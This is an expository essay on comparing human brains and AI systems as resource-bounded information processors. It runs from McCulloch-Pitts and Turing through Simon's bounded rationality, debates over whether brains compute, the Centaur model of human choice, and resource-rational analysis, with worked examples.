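# Human Brains and AI Systems as Limited Information Processors: What the Comparison Shows and Where It Fails

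## What is being compared, and what it means for a system to be bounded

A human brain and an AI system both take in information, keep some of it, transform it and act on the result, using finite time, memory, computation, energy and communication. A *bounded system* is one whose performance suffers because these resources are limited. Every brain and every computer is bounded, since no physical object has an endless supply of any of them, but they differ in which limits apply and how tightly. Scientists have compared the two since the 1940s, first to explain how nerve cells could produce thought and soon afterwards to estimate what machines might do. Researchers in AI safety, who study how to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, have adopted the comparison and now rely on it a good deal.

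### Nerve cells and calculating machines

The comparison was a loose metaphor before it was scientific. In the 1850s, an English newspaper called the telegraph network a nervous system of the planet (Gershenson, *Intelligence as information processing*, 2021). The neuropsychiatrist Warren McCulloch and the mathematician Walter Pitts gave the idea a technical form in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943). A neuron is a nerve cell that sends brief pulses down a fibre called an axon, and a synapse is the junction where one neuron's pulse makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. McCulloch and Pitts assumed that a neuron either fires or does not, that it fires when a fixed number of its synapses are active at nearly the same moment, and that one active inhibitory synapse is enough to stop it. Given those assumptions, "this neuron is firing now" is a proposition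 that is either true or false, and the wiring between neurons carries out logical operations. For example, a neuron that needs two simultaneous pulses to fire computes "and", while one that needs only one of two computes "or".

Their worked example is an illusion. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment feels warm, while one that stays there feels only cold. Let $N_1$ and $N_2$ stand for the firing of the heat and cold receptors, $N_3$ and $N_4$ for the firing of the neurons behind the sensations of heat and cold, and let time $t$ run in steps of one synaptic delay. Then

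$N_3(t) \equiv N_1(t-1) \lor [N_2(t-3) \land \lnot N_2(t-2)]$

$N_4(t) \equiv N_2(t-2) \land N_2(t-1)$

The heat neuron fires if the heat receptor has just fired, or if the cold receptor fired and then stopped. The cold neuron fires only after two cold signals in a row. McCulloch and Pitts drew a small net that does this, and they proved that a net exists for any rule of the same general kind.

They added that it is easily shown that a net with a tape to write on and a scanner to read it can compute whatever a Turing machine (an idealised computer with unlimited memory) can, and nothing more. Without the tape, it can compute only some of those things. So in their formalism, a bare net of neurons falls short of the ideal computer because it has too little memory. They cautioned, however, that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation". Real neurons change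 their thresholds with their chemistry, and real learning outlasts sleep and coma. Later users of the comparison have often forgotten this disclaimer. The historian Tara Abraham, in *(Physio)logical Circuits*, notes that both scientists and historians treat the 1943 paper as a landmark of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had conceived the ideal machine, made the comparison in the other direction. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) explained the digital computer by comparing it to a human clerk who follows a book of rules and works on paper. The machine's store corresponds to the clerk's paper. He measured a store's capacity as the base-two logarithm of the number of states it can be in. The unit is the binary digit, or *bit*, which is enough to record the answer to one yes-or-no question.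 A wheel with three positions has a capacity of about 1.6 bits, and the computer then running at Manchester had a capacity of about 165,000 bits.

Turing cited estimates of the brain's storage capacity from 10^10 to 10^15 bits and leaned towards the low end. He guessed that 10^9 would be enough for a machine to play his imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. He expected programming to be the hard part. At his own rate of a thousand digits of program a day, sixty people would need the whole fifty years, so he proposed building a simple "child" machine and teaching it. To predict when machines will match human performance, people still start with an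 estimate of the brain's capacity and guess how much of it matters.

John von Neumann, who had helped design the first computers that stored their own programs, compared the brain and the computer part by part in *The Computer and the Brain*. He was writing it for lectures at Yale in the spring of 1956, but illness prevented him from giving them, and the unfinished manuscript was published in May 1958, after his death (University of St Andrews, *Von Neumann Silliman lectures*). By his figures, a neuron takes about a hundredth of a second to fire and recover, and the vacuum tubes and transistors of the day were ten thousand to a hundred thousand times faster. Neurons had the advantage in size and energy use, by a factor of a hundred million or more. He inferred from these ratios that an efficient brain would do many things at once, while an efficient machine would do them one after another.

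Von Neumann also noticed that nerves signal quantities by how often they fire, which gives a precision of two or three decimal places, where computers needed ten or twelve. Since errors grow in a long calculation, the brain could hardly be working through long chains of arithmetic. Much of that contrast has since disappeared, because the chips that run current AI systems perform thousands of operations in parallel, often on numbers with two or three significant digits. In an introduction to a later edition of his book, quoted in *Von Neumann on the brain* (2015), the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland concluded that the brain had never been a serial, digital machine, though von Neumann had called it digital at first sight. Whether the brain computes at all is still disputed.

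### Simon puts the limits into the theory

In 1955, Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, took the further step of using the brain's limits to explain how people think. Economists at the time assumed that people know their options, can rank every outcome and can calculate which option is best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon replied that there was no evidence that people make, or could make, these calculations when facing a choice of any complexity. He proposed treating people's limited ability to calculate as part of the problem they face, and wrote that some of what a theorist calls the environment may lie inside the organism's skin.

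Simon's example is a man selling a house who must accept or refuse each offer before the next arrives. Ideally, the lowest price he accepts on a given day equals the price he can expect to get eventually if he doesn't sell that day and sets all his later minimums ideally too. A seller who knew the probabilities of all future offers could calculate this minimum by working backwards from a final date. Ordinary sellers don't know them, so the man starts with a high minimum, adjusts it as offers come in, and takes the first offer that meets it. Simon called this changing minimum an aspiration level. It rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, so the search tends to end.

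Chess shows how much work this saves. Simon estimated that sixteen moves from a middle-game position, eight per side, allow about 10^24 legal continuations. By looking for a clearly winning position and then checking the opponent's replies, he cut the lines he had to examine in two test positions to fewer than a hundred. Two positions are a small sample, and he called the estimate rough, but the gap is so wide that this hardly matters. This approach is called *bounded rationality*, and one later version of it, resource rationality, concerns the best use of limited computation.

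Simon thought about machines in the same terms. He expected that if a computer and a person took the same broad intelligence test, each would do brilliantly on parts where the other did very badly. Yet he made a bad forecast in 1965. Lindsay McSweeney, in a note to the 2010 reprint of *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, recalls him announcing that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

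### The machines on the other side

Today, brains are mostly compared with *language models*. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and running again. Its output depends on its *parameters*, the adjustable numbers, often many billions of them, that set how strongly one internal quantity affects another. Parameters are its closest counterpart to the strengths of synapses. *Training* adjusts them to improve the output's score, first on large bodies of text and then on tasks with graded answers.

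Engineers count computation in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. FLOP is a total and FLOP/s is a rate, and confusing the two invalidates any comparison with a brain. The *context window* is the maximum number of tokens the model can process at once. Text outside it has no effect on the next token unless a person or another program puts it back in. An *agent* is a system that chooses actions towards a goal over many steps. In current AI, this is usually a language model running in a loop with tools such as a web browser, and the tools' results are added to the context window.

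Bits measure storage, but they can also measure how much a receiver learns from a message, which is how Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used them. As Gershenson explains, a string that repeats one symbol endlessly carries no information, because the receiver can predict all of it, while each toss of a fair coin carries one bit. A brain or a disk can therefore store many bits and still pass on very few per second.

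### Where a limit comes from

All these systems are bounded, but their limits have different origins, and how far a limit can be generalised from one system to another depends on its origin. McCulloch and Pitts gave the speed of a nerve signal as under one metre per second in thin axons and over 150 in thick ones. The speed of light, 300 million metres per second, is a physical limit that applies to brains and data centres alike. The much lower speed of nerve signals is a bottleneck of a particular design. It comes from the way a living membrane transmits a pulse, and a copper wire does not share it. The brain does not make all its axons thick because thick fibres take up room and living tissue needs food, so here the limit is a budget, which evolution set. AI developers also have budgets, in money, chips and electricity.

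Any limit that physics sets on brains also applies to machines. A limit that comes from the brain's design applies only to machines with the same bottleneck, and designs change. Von Neumann's contrast between parallel brains and serial machines, for example, became outdated as machines changed. A limit set by a resource budget lasts only until someone raises the budget. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, trace human limits to anatomy, physiology and metabolism, and treat them as fixed when working out how a person should think. That is reasonable for an adult human, but a company can change the corresponding limits of its AI system from one version to the next.

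People and machines are both bounded. A computer that examined a billion continuations every second would need about 32 million years to get through Simon's 10^24. It has to skip nearly all of them, as the human player does, though it isn't limited to a hundred. Lieder and Griffiths recount that AI researchers developed the idea of *bounded optimality* for programs on limited hardware. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the same hardware could run would do better. Psychologists later applied the idea to human minds. Since the word "bounded" doesn't distinguish a brain from an AI system, a comparison has to name the limit and give its size.

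### Three levels of description

Many comparisons go wrong because what is being compared changes partway through. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr separated three questions about any system that processes information: what problem it solves (the computational level), what procedure it uses (the algorithmic level), and what physical parts carry out that procedure (the implementational level).

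In an example from Turing's paper, the interrogator in the imitation game asks for 34957 plus 70764 and, after about thirty seconds, gets the answer 105621. At the level of the problem, this is a mistake, since the sum is 105721. At the level of procedure, it is exactly the mistake someone would make by adding column by column from the right and forgetting to carry a one into the hundreds. At the level of physical parts, the player might be a person with neurons or a machine with vacuum tubes, and we can't tell which from the answer. We may not be able to tell the procedure either, because a machine could add correctly in binary and then change a digit to pass for human.

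McCulloch and Pitts recognised that indefinitely many different nets produce the same behaviour, so nobody can infer the net from the behaviour alone. When an AI system and a person give the same answers, they have solved the same problem, but showing that they solved it in the same way requires separate evidence. The reverse inference, from parts to performance, is also unreliable. Transistors switch faster than neurons, but how long a machine takes to solve a problem also depends on its procedure, particularly on how many steps must wait for earlier ones.

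### When an analogy supports a conclusion

Reasoning from brains to machines is reasoning by analogy, and the philosopher Mary Hesse gave the standard account of it in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963). Physicists once pictured a gas as a crowd of tiny billiard balls. They knew that balls and molecules both move and collide, and that molecules have no colour. They did not yet know whether molecules shared the other properties of billiard balls. Hesse called these three groups of properties the positive, negative and neutral analogy. The neutral analogy is where researchers can learn something new.

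A long list of similarities between two systems does not show that they share a further feature. On Hesse's account, the known similarities must be causally connected, in the familiar case, to the feature being predicted, and no known difference may break that connection in the new case. Turing had already argued that people gave too much weight to the fact that computers and nervous systems both run on electricity. Charles Babbage's planned nineteenth-century computer was entirely mechanical and could in principle have done the same calculations, so electricity has no bearing on what a computer can compute. Turing advised looking for similarities of function instead. Gershenson uses a looser standard, judging a metaphor by whether it helps people understand or build things. That standard is fair for finding hypotheses but too weak for an argument on which someone's safety depends, because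 a useful metaphor can still lead to a false prediction.

The shared feature must, then, be relevant to the feature inferred. Suppose someone argues that a person cannot read ten thousand pages in an afternoon, that an AI system is bounded too, and that it therefore cannot read them either. The argument fails because the person is limited by human reading speed, and the machine does not have that limit. Suppose instead someone argues that people lose track of a long document because they can hold little in mind, and that a language model will too because it can also hold only a limited amount of information. This shared limit is relevant, but the conclusion still depends on the sizes of the document and the model's context window, because the whole document may fit.

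AI safety researchers draw conclusions of this form for three purposes. The first is to estimate AI capability, using the brain's computation and its limits to predict what machines will be able to do. The second is containment, which means keeping an AI system's effects within limits set by its operators. Researchers propose doing this by giving the machine some of the limits that people have. The third is oversight, which means judging whether an AI system's output is acceptable, and here the most important limits are those of the person judging.

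## Whether the brain is an information processor at all

People who call the brain an information processor can mean at least four things. The *literal claim* is that the brain computes in the same sense that a pocket calculator does. The *modelling claim* is that scientists learn something by describing the brain as if it computed, whether or not it does. The *measurement claim* is that researchers can measure, in bits, how closely the responses of a person or a nerve depend on the input. The *likeness claim* is that the artificial networks in AI systems work as brains do. Critics and defenders often argue about different claims, with critics attacking the literal claim and defenders supporting the modelling claim.

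Someone can accept any of these claims and reject the next. A brain might literally compute, but in a way too tangled for any computational model of it to be useful. Meteorologists can model a storm well on a computer, but the model gives no measurement in bits until someone lists the possible inputs and outputs. An engineer can measure how many bits per second a telegraph operator and a modem each send without learning whether the operator's hand works like a modem. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth called the phrase "information processing" unhelpfully vague, partly because information theory can describe almost anything, including things that process nothing.

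### Who programs the brain

The neuroscientist Romain Brette is a persistent critic of the claim that the brain is literally a computer. In *Brains as Computers*, Brette (2022) defines a computer as a thing that someone can program, and a program as a set of explicit instructions that fully determines the thing's behaviour in advance. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield believed that the mind was separate from the brain and programmed it, so for him the brain was a computer in this sense. Most neuroscientists reject that separation, and Brette argues that this leaves them with no programmer. Evolution selects among random changes and writes no instructions. Learning alters the strengths of synapses, but it follows biological rules, and a cat cannot reprogram itself to play chess.

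Brette was answering Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap, who had argued earlier in 2022 that the dispute is over two meanings of "computer". Outside computer science, the word usually means something like a laptop, which runs stored instructions one after another, and the brain plainly isn't a computer in that sense. Computer scientists use the word for any physical machinery that could in theory compute every function for which an algorithm exists. Richards and Lillicrap held that brains literally meet this definition, since a person with pencil and paper can carry out any program given enough time and patience.

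Brette objects to the argument that the brain is a computer because it can "in theory" compute any function. A large enough pile of loose transistors could also do so if someone wired it correctly, but nobody calls the pile a computer. Similarly, McCulloch and Pitts's theorem shows that a net exists for every logical rule of the kind they considered, but someone still has to choose the connections, and a brain has no way to install them on request.

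This argument works well against anyone who infers that brains are computers because artificial networks can compute anything. It works less well against the example of a person calculating with a pencil, who needs no rewiring. In 2022 Brette conceded that an educated person following the rules of multiplication might literally be a computer, in a trivial sense. But in his 2026 book, excerpted in *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt*, he writes that neither a brain nor a person can be a computer in any literal sense, because neither is programmable. That claim is hard to reconcile with the clerks, mostly women, whom laboratories once employed under the job title "computer" to work through calculations by rule.

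Brette points out that although people learn to calculate, it doesn't follow that seeing, walking and deciding consist of unconscious calculation. The vocabulary makes this easy to miss. Engineers took words such as "memory" from human abilities and applied them to machines, and neuroscientists then borrowed the words back to explain the abilities. Brette calls this a double metaphor and thinks it accounts for much of the appeal of comparing brains to computers.

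Brette also distinguishes an algorithm from a model. The planets follow laws that a computer can simulate, but they do not carry out a list of elementary operations. Similarly, the Hodgkin-Huxley equations describe how the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane changes. A computer solves them in small numerical steps that the membrane does not take. So a successful simulation of a neuron is not evidence for the literal claim. It does not count against the modelling claim either, since he accepts the equations as a good model.

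### Whether anything at all computes

Another objection is that the literal claim is true but trivial. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every program of a certain simple kind. For example, a rock warming in the sun passes through a series of slightly different physical states. If we label those states alternately A and B, the rock has run a program that switches back and forth between two states. John Searle made a similar point in 1990 about the wall behind him, arguing that it has so many moving molecules that some pattern among them must match the structure of a word processor. If computing requires nothing more than this, saying that the brain computes tells us almost nothing about it.

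David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that Putnam's labels record only what the rock happened to do, whereas a program also determines what would have happened from a different state or with a different input. Chalmers found that requiring the labels to cover these other cases was still too weak, because a rock containing something like a clock and a dial could meet that requirement for simple programs. The states of an interesting program have many parts, like the cells of a computer's memory, so he also required each part to correspond to its own region of the physical system, and the regions to affect one another as the program prescribes. An arbitrary set of labels will almost never meet this requirement. Chalmers accepted that very simple computations are still widespread on this account, but complicated ones are rare, and finding one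 reveals something about the object.

The philosopher Corey Maley proposes a stricter test in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer* (2022). Under this test, a thing computes when a mechanism in it manipulates representations and is sensitive only to the property that does the representing. A digital computer might represent the number 86 with a row of circuit elements, each at five volts or zero, while an analog computer might use one element at 86 volts. Changing those voltages by the right mechanism counts as computing, but warming the circuit with a hair dryer doesn't. Maley excludes lifts and light switches because their states represent nothing, even though they also pass through definite states in a fixed order.

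His biological example is a moth that bats hunt by echolocation. The moth's ear turns sound into nerve pulses, or *spikes*, and louder sound produces more of them per second. The moth steers away from the source when the rate is low, but when the rate is high, which means the bat is close, it flies erratically or shuts its wings and drops. The spike rate represents the bat's nearness, and the circuits that drive the wings respond to that rate. By Maley's test this is literally a computation, and probably an analog one, since one quantity represents another by its size. Brette's objection about programming doesn't apply, because the computation requires no programmer and the moth needn't be able to compute anything else.

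Maley's test could also give a negative answer, which makes it more useful than a definition that everything passes. However, it depends on what counts as a representation, and Maley admits that neuroscientists disagree about that. The spike rate rises as the bat approaches, but Brette disputes that it *represents* the bat.

### Codes without a reader

Neuroscientists commonly say that a neuron "encodes" a sound or a colour in its spikes. Brette (2018), in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, made three arguments against this description. First, a neuron's spike count may track a sound's direction very well in an experiment where only direction varies, but outside the laboratory loudness and pitch vary too, and many different combinations could produce the same count. Second, a code informs only someone who already knows what its symbols refer to, while an animal has to build that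 knowledge from its own senses and movements. Third, a code suggests that causes run one way, from sender to receiver, but spikes are part of a loop in which the brain moves the body and the movement changes what the senses pick up next.

Heart cells fire faster when a person runs faster, so an observer could estimate running speed from their firing, but it would be odd to say that the heart encodes running speed. In *Neural coding*, a reply to his commentators, Brette (2019) traced the similar confusion about neurons to the observer, who can see both the stimulus and the spikes and so can translate one into the other. Nothing inside the head has access to both. If some part of the brain did read the code, we would still have to explain how that part understands it, perhaps by positing a second reader inside the first.

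Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, agrees that there is no inner reader, but in *Codes, communication and cognition* (2019) he thinks the phrase "neural code" is harmless, because Shannon's theory is about how faithfully a signal travels through a channel, not what the signal means. He challenges Brette to name an ability that scientists cannot explain causally while using the phrase. Barack and Jaegle (2019), in *Codes, Functions, and Causes*, add that one quantity can carry Shannon information about another without any algorithm. They also think the loop is less of a problem than Brette supposes, since a circular system can consist of pairs of parts that each act in a straight line.

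Brette concedes that the optic nerve is a real bottleneck between the eye and the rest of the brain, and that it is legitimate to ask about noise and redundancy in it. But he does not accept that a theory of perception follows from this.

The measurement claim needs much less than a theory of perception. Let $S$ be the stimulus and $R$ the response. The information that the response gives about the stimulus is

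$I(S;R) = \sum_{s,r} p(s,r)\,\log_2 \dfrac{p(s,r)}{p(s)\,p(r)}$

where $p(s,r)$ is how often stimulus $s$ and response $r$ occur together, and $p(s)$ and $p(r)$ are how often each occurs overall. Suppose that one of four equally likely lights comes on and a person presses the matching key. Someone who never errs conveys 2 bits per press. Someone who presses at random conveys none. Someone who is right 80 per cent of the time, with the errors spread evenly over the other three keys, conveys about 0.96 bits, so one mistake in five costs more than half the information.

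Here the experimenter, who chose the lights and labelled the keys, reads the "code", so nobody has to find another reader in the person's head. The figure depends on the task as well as the person, and eight lights might give a different one. In the talk *Brains beyond computers*, Brette (2026) extended his criticism to the concept of information itself, which he called poorly suited to studying biological cognition. His criticism, even if correct, would not change the finding that the key presses carry 0.96 bits.

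### Living matter as hardware

In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, written for general readers and published in January 2026, Seth argues against *computational functionalism*, the view that carrying out the right computation is enough to produce consciousness. On that view, the brain is hardware that other hardware could replace. Engineers separate a computer's program from the machine so that the same program can run on any suitable machine. Seth argues that evolution had no reason to separate the two in brains, and that maintaining the separation would take a lot of energy. Neurons also have to keep themselves alive, and their signalling is tied to that work. He cites a finding by Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels that some neurons apparently fire to clear the waste products of their own metabolism, which means that a perfect silicon copy of such a neuron would need a metabolism too.

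In a well-known thought experiment, usually associated with Chalmers, surgeons replace a brain's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that behave identically. If the mind survives every replacement, the material can't matter. Seth objects that such parts are impossible, so the replacement could never begin. He also points out that an algorithm stays the same whether a step takes a microsecond or a million years, while a living cell dies if it stops for long.

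The evidence that brains lack a clean division between hardware and software seems good, but its implications are less clear. The LessWrong essay *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* grants that the brain has non-computational features that could be essential to consciousness, but objects that Seth gives no strong evidence that they are. Johannes Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, doubts that most of the properties Seth discusses are unique to living things. Harnad, in his comment on Brette, gives the example of an artificial heart, which pumps blood without being a living muscle because it leaves out the biology that pumping doesn't need. Thinking may likewise not require a perfect copy of a neuron, but this is an open question.

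Seth's conclusion is also only about consciousness. He defines intelligence by what a system does, and says that present AI systems are arguably intelligent already. If he is right, a digital computer that outperforms people at every task might have no experiences. His argument doesn't limit which tasks a computer can do, so anyone who cites it as a reason to expect weak machines has confused consciousness with intelligence.

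### Calling the computer a brain

So far the comparison has likened brains to computers. Baria and Cross (2021), in *The brain is a computer is a brain*, worry about likening computers to brains, which companies and journalists do to explain AI to the public. They think it makes machines seem wiser than they are and people seem less complex. Their main example comes from Stanford's medical centre, where administrators got access to COVID-19 vaccines ahead of front-line staff. The administrators blamed an algorithm, and the staff gathered in the lobby to curse it. Many people thought machine learning had made the decision, but the algorithm was a fairly simple formula designed by a few people.

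Baria and Cross argue that describing the brain to the public as a computer can be unwise even if it literally is one under a technical definition. They compare this to a public institution advertising a gun as a hole-puncher, which is also literally true. That seems right as a point about communication, whether or not Richards and Lillicrap are right about the definition. The evidence of actual harm is weaker. The experiments Baria and Cross cite show that people's attitudes shift when a writer calls crime a beast or a virus, which are different metaphors from the brain as a computer. Nobody tested whether the Stanford staff would have directed their anger elsewhere if the administrators had said "formula".

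### Whether AI networks work as brains do

Researchers can test the likeness claim more directly than the others, and the largest attempt so far is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025. They gathered records of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people had made over ten million choices, and wrote out each session in ordinary English. They then added a small set of parameters to Meta's language model Llama 3.1 and trained those parameters to predict each participant's next choice.

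Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants whose data they had held back from training. In nearly every experiment, it predicted these people's choices better than the models psychologists had built for that task. It also did well when the experimenters changed a task's cover story or structure, and on some kinds of task missing from its training. A lookup table of past answers could not have done this. After training, the model's internal activity also predicted brain scans better than before, although it had not been trained on scans. Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as a step towards a single model of human cognition.

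As with the sum in Turing's paper, two systems that give the same answers may not use the same procedure. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues made this point about artificial networks in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022). At that time, these networks were the best predictors of the mistakes people make in recognising photographs and of the brain signals that accompany recognition. But in ordinary photographs, many features occur together. A cat has both a cat's outline and a cat's fur, so a network that relies on fur will agree with a person who relies on outline, and the network's activity will correlate with the person's brain activity.

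Researchers can test whether a system relies on shape or texture by changing one while holding the other fixed. Robert Geirhos and colleagues did this with pictures such as a cat's outline filled with an elephant's skin. People mostly answered "cat", while standard networks tended to answer "elephant". Bowers and colleagues argued that networks explain very little of what psychologists have learned from such controlled experiments, and that high prediction scores on uncontrolled pictures cannot make up for this.

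Bowers and another group of colleagues later applied the same reasoning to Centaur. People can usually repeat about seven digits after hearing them once, and Centaur could reproduce 256. It also reported reaction times of a millisecond, which is too fast for human nerves. The reaction times are weak evidence, since a language model asked for a reaction time only writes down a number. The digit result is stronger evidence, because many theories explain human choices by how little people can hold in mind, and a system without that limit must be making similar choices in some other way. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the description of a task with an instruction to choose option A, and Centaur kept giving the answers typical of the original participants. It seems to have picked up regularities in the answers, at least in part, without using the task as a participant does.

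Centaur can still help psychologists improve their theories. If it predicts some choices that a simple theory misses, the theory has left out something predictable, and the psychologist can look for it in those choices. Binz and colleagues used Centaur this way to improve a model of how people choose between products. This supports the modelling claim, but Centaur is weak evidence for the likeness claim, because experiments that change one thing at a time have mostly counted against that claim. In terms of Marr's levels, Centaur matches people on many problems, but it has not yet been shown to use the same procedure.

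### What each use of the comparison requires

Psychologists who explain human thinking by its limits need only the modelling claim. They can test whether people choose as if they were trying to limit computation without settling whether neurons compute. Forecasters who count the brain's operations also need less than the literal claim. They must assume that a machine could do what the brain does with some amount of computation. For them, Seth's point about neurons' metabolism is mainly a reason to be unsure how much biological detail to count. They also need part of the likeness claim, because the count would be a poor guide if a machine used its operations far better or worse than a brain does.

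The proposals for making machines safe require more, because each depends on a likeness between particular mechanisms that researchers have to establish by experiments on the machine in question. Someone who wants to hold a machine to human limits has to show that the limit restricts the machine as it restricts a person, and Centaur's recall of 256 digits shows that this can't be assumed. Researchers need the same kind of evidence to compare a model's written reasoning with human working memory, or to design an AI system in which one part steers another as in the brain.

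Measuring how fast a person can review text relies only on the measurement claim. The experimenter chooses the texts, defines the possible verdicts and times the reader, and the result would still be valid even if Brette and Seth were right about everything else.

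## Human intelligence explained by its limits

Simon used people's limits to explain how they choose, and Thomas Griffiths's *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) uses them to explain human intelligence as a whole. Griffiths wrote that people have to solve all their problems in a short life, with a single brain of fixed capacity, and with no way to copy its contents into another brain. He argued that several traits that seem necessary for intelligence are instead good responses to these limits, so a machine without the limits could be intelligent without the traits.

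### Three limits and their consequences

People live short lives, so they have few examples to learn from. Someone who needed to see thousands of tigers to learn what one looks like would be killed before they learned, and even a lifetime of study provides less than a million hours of experience. The length of life also affects when to learn. Trying something new is more useful when there are many later chances to use the result, so people should explore when young and rely on what they know when old. Some psychologists explain human childhood this way.

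A learner needs *inductive bias* to learn from few examples. Machine-learning researchers define this as any factor besides the data that influences the learner's conclusion. A gazelle that runs soon after birth relies mostly on bias, while a robot that learns to move its joints by trial and error relies on data. Engineers with enough money can usually get more data, which often works better than designing a good bias. People can't increase their data in this way, so they need the bias.

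The brain's fixed computing capacity forces people to break problems into parts. A planner with enough computation could work out every step to the final goal and would not need subgoals. Griffiths thinks this is why some moves by AI programs seemed alien to Go experts. Each move slightly raised the chance of winning much later but served no subgoal that a person could identify.

Griffiths's clearest example is the Rubik's cube. Mathematicians have proved that 20 moves are always enough to solve it, and he describes the shortest solutions as entries in a gigantic lookup table without much structure. A complete table would need about 43 quintillion entries, one for each position, so ordinary solving programs use smaller tables and some searching. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves. They memorise between a few dozen and a few hundred short sequences and work through subgoals, such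 as completing one side. Their solutions are more than twice as long as necessary, but the method is very good for a solver with limited memory, because all of it fits in a booklet.

Language, teaching and culture exist because brains can't connect to each other directly. When a problem is too big for one life or one brain, people have to pool their results, which they can do only by speaking, drawing, writing and demonstrating. Teachers help students learn more in a short life by choosing the most useful examples. Companies and scientific journals let people divide up the work and preserve the results after the workers have died.

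Griffiths offers a model of how this could work, based on a statistical method called the particle filter. Each person holds one hypothesis, and people in the next generation tend to learn from someone whose hypothesis explained recent observations well. Over the generations, the share of people holding each hypothesis comes to approximate the probability that a perfect reasoner with all the data would give it, although nobody has seen all the data. Machines can directly copy what other machines have learned, so they don't need this indirect method.

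The argument explains why these traits are useful to people, but not why only people have some of them, since Griffiths accepts that all vertebrates share the three limits. It predicts that machines could do without the traits, not that they will lack them. Language models learn from text that people wrote, which is full of subgoals, explanations and lessons, so a model could pick up the traits without having the limits behind them.

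### Counting the cost of thinking

The economic theory that Simon criticised ignores the effort of finding the action with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is. *Resource rationality* includes that effort, and applies to procedures for deciding as well as to the decisions themselves. Lieder and Griffiths define the best procedure $h^*$ for a brain $B$ as

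$h^* = \arg\max_{h \in H_B} \left( \mathbb{E}[u(\text{result})] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}(t_h, \rho, \lambda)] \right)$

where $H_B$ is the set of procedures the brain can carry out and $u$ is the utility of the result. The cost depends on how long the procedure takes ($t_h$), how much mental capacity it occupies ($\rho$), and how valuable that capacity would be for something else ($\lambda$). Both averages depend on what the person knows at the start and on the environment.

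Nobody has to solve this equation before making a decision, since solving it would take more thought than the decision itself. On this account, evolution, development and learning have usually found a good procedure already, and the person only carries it out.

Suppose someone must choose between two restaurants, one of which is better. Each past visit they recall indicates the better one with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The right choice is worth 100 points and the wrong one nothing. The person recalls some number of visits and chooses the restaurant that most of them indicate. The last three columns show the expected points after deducting a fixed amount for each visit recalled, for three different deductions.

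| Visits recalled | Chance of choosing correctly | Cost of 2 each | Cost of 3 each | Cost of 5 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 70.0% | 68.0 | 67.0 | **65.0** |
| 3 | 78.4% | 72.4 | **69.4** | 63.4 |
| 5 | 83.7% | **73.7** | 68.7 | 58.7 |
| 7 | 87.4% | 73.4 | 66.4 | 52.4 |

Each extra pair of recalled visits makes the right choice more likely, but by less than the pair before. With a recall penalty of 3 points, the best plan is to recall three visits, even though this leads to the wrong choice more than a fifth of the time. Someone who follows this plan would seem careless to an observer who counts only mistakes.

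The person can do better still by stopping when the first two visits agree, because a third could not change the majority. This lowers the average number of visits to 2.42 and raises the expected result from 69.4 to 71.1 points. *Sampling with Costs* (2015) gives a simple rule for such decisions, using the example of someone trying on jeans. The shopper should try on one more pair only if the expected improvement outweighs the time and effort of trying it on.

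That rule works badly in the restaurant case. A second visit can only agree with the first or produce a tie, so by itself it doesn't raise the chance of being right, and a person following the rule would stop after one visit with 67 points. The second visit is useful because it makes a third one useful. Researchers call the expected improvement in a decision, minus a penalty for the extra thought, the *value of computation*. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) explains that this value has to include the value of later computations that a step makes possible.

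*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, 1995) compares bounded optimality, from which resource rationality derives, with three other standards of rationality. A perfectly rational agent always takes the best action immediately, which is impossible in any interesting environment because working out the action takes time. A *calculatively* rational agent eventually finds the action that would have been best when it began to think. A chess program of this kind finds the right move but may take 10^50 times too long. An agent with *metalevel* rationality chooses the best computations for each decision, but choosing them is often harder than solving the original problem.

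Bounded optimality, which they proposed, requires only the best program that the hardware can run. An agent can meet this standard because some program must be the best of those available. Russell and Subramanian acknowledged Simon and the statistician I. J. Good as forerunners, and Eric Horvitz had used the term in 1987. But they made the idea precise enough to prove that particular programs were bounded-optimal, and they illustrated the results with a model of an automated mail-sorting facility.

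### Whether the costs can explain anything

The restaurant example also illustrates critics' concern that different results would all seem to confirm the theory unless someone measures the penalty for recall separately. If the person recalls one visit, a psychologist can say that recall carries a penalty of 5 points and that the person is resource-rational. If the person recalls three or five visits, the psychologist can say the same with a penalty of 3 or 2 points.

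Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs made the general objection in a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths' article. They pointed out that models of decision-making assume limited time, models of memory assume limited storage, and models of language assume that speaking takes effort. With no rule about what counts as a limit, researchers can invent a new limit for each finding and end up with just-so stories. Bates and his co-authors proposed using the same limit in all of these models, the number of bits a mental channel can carry.

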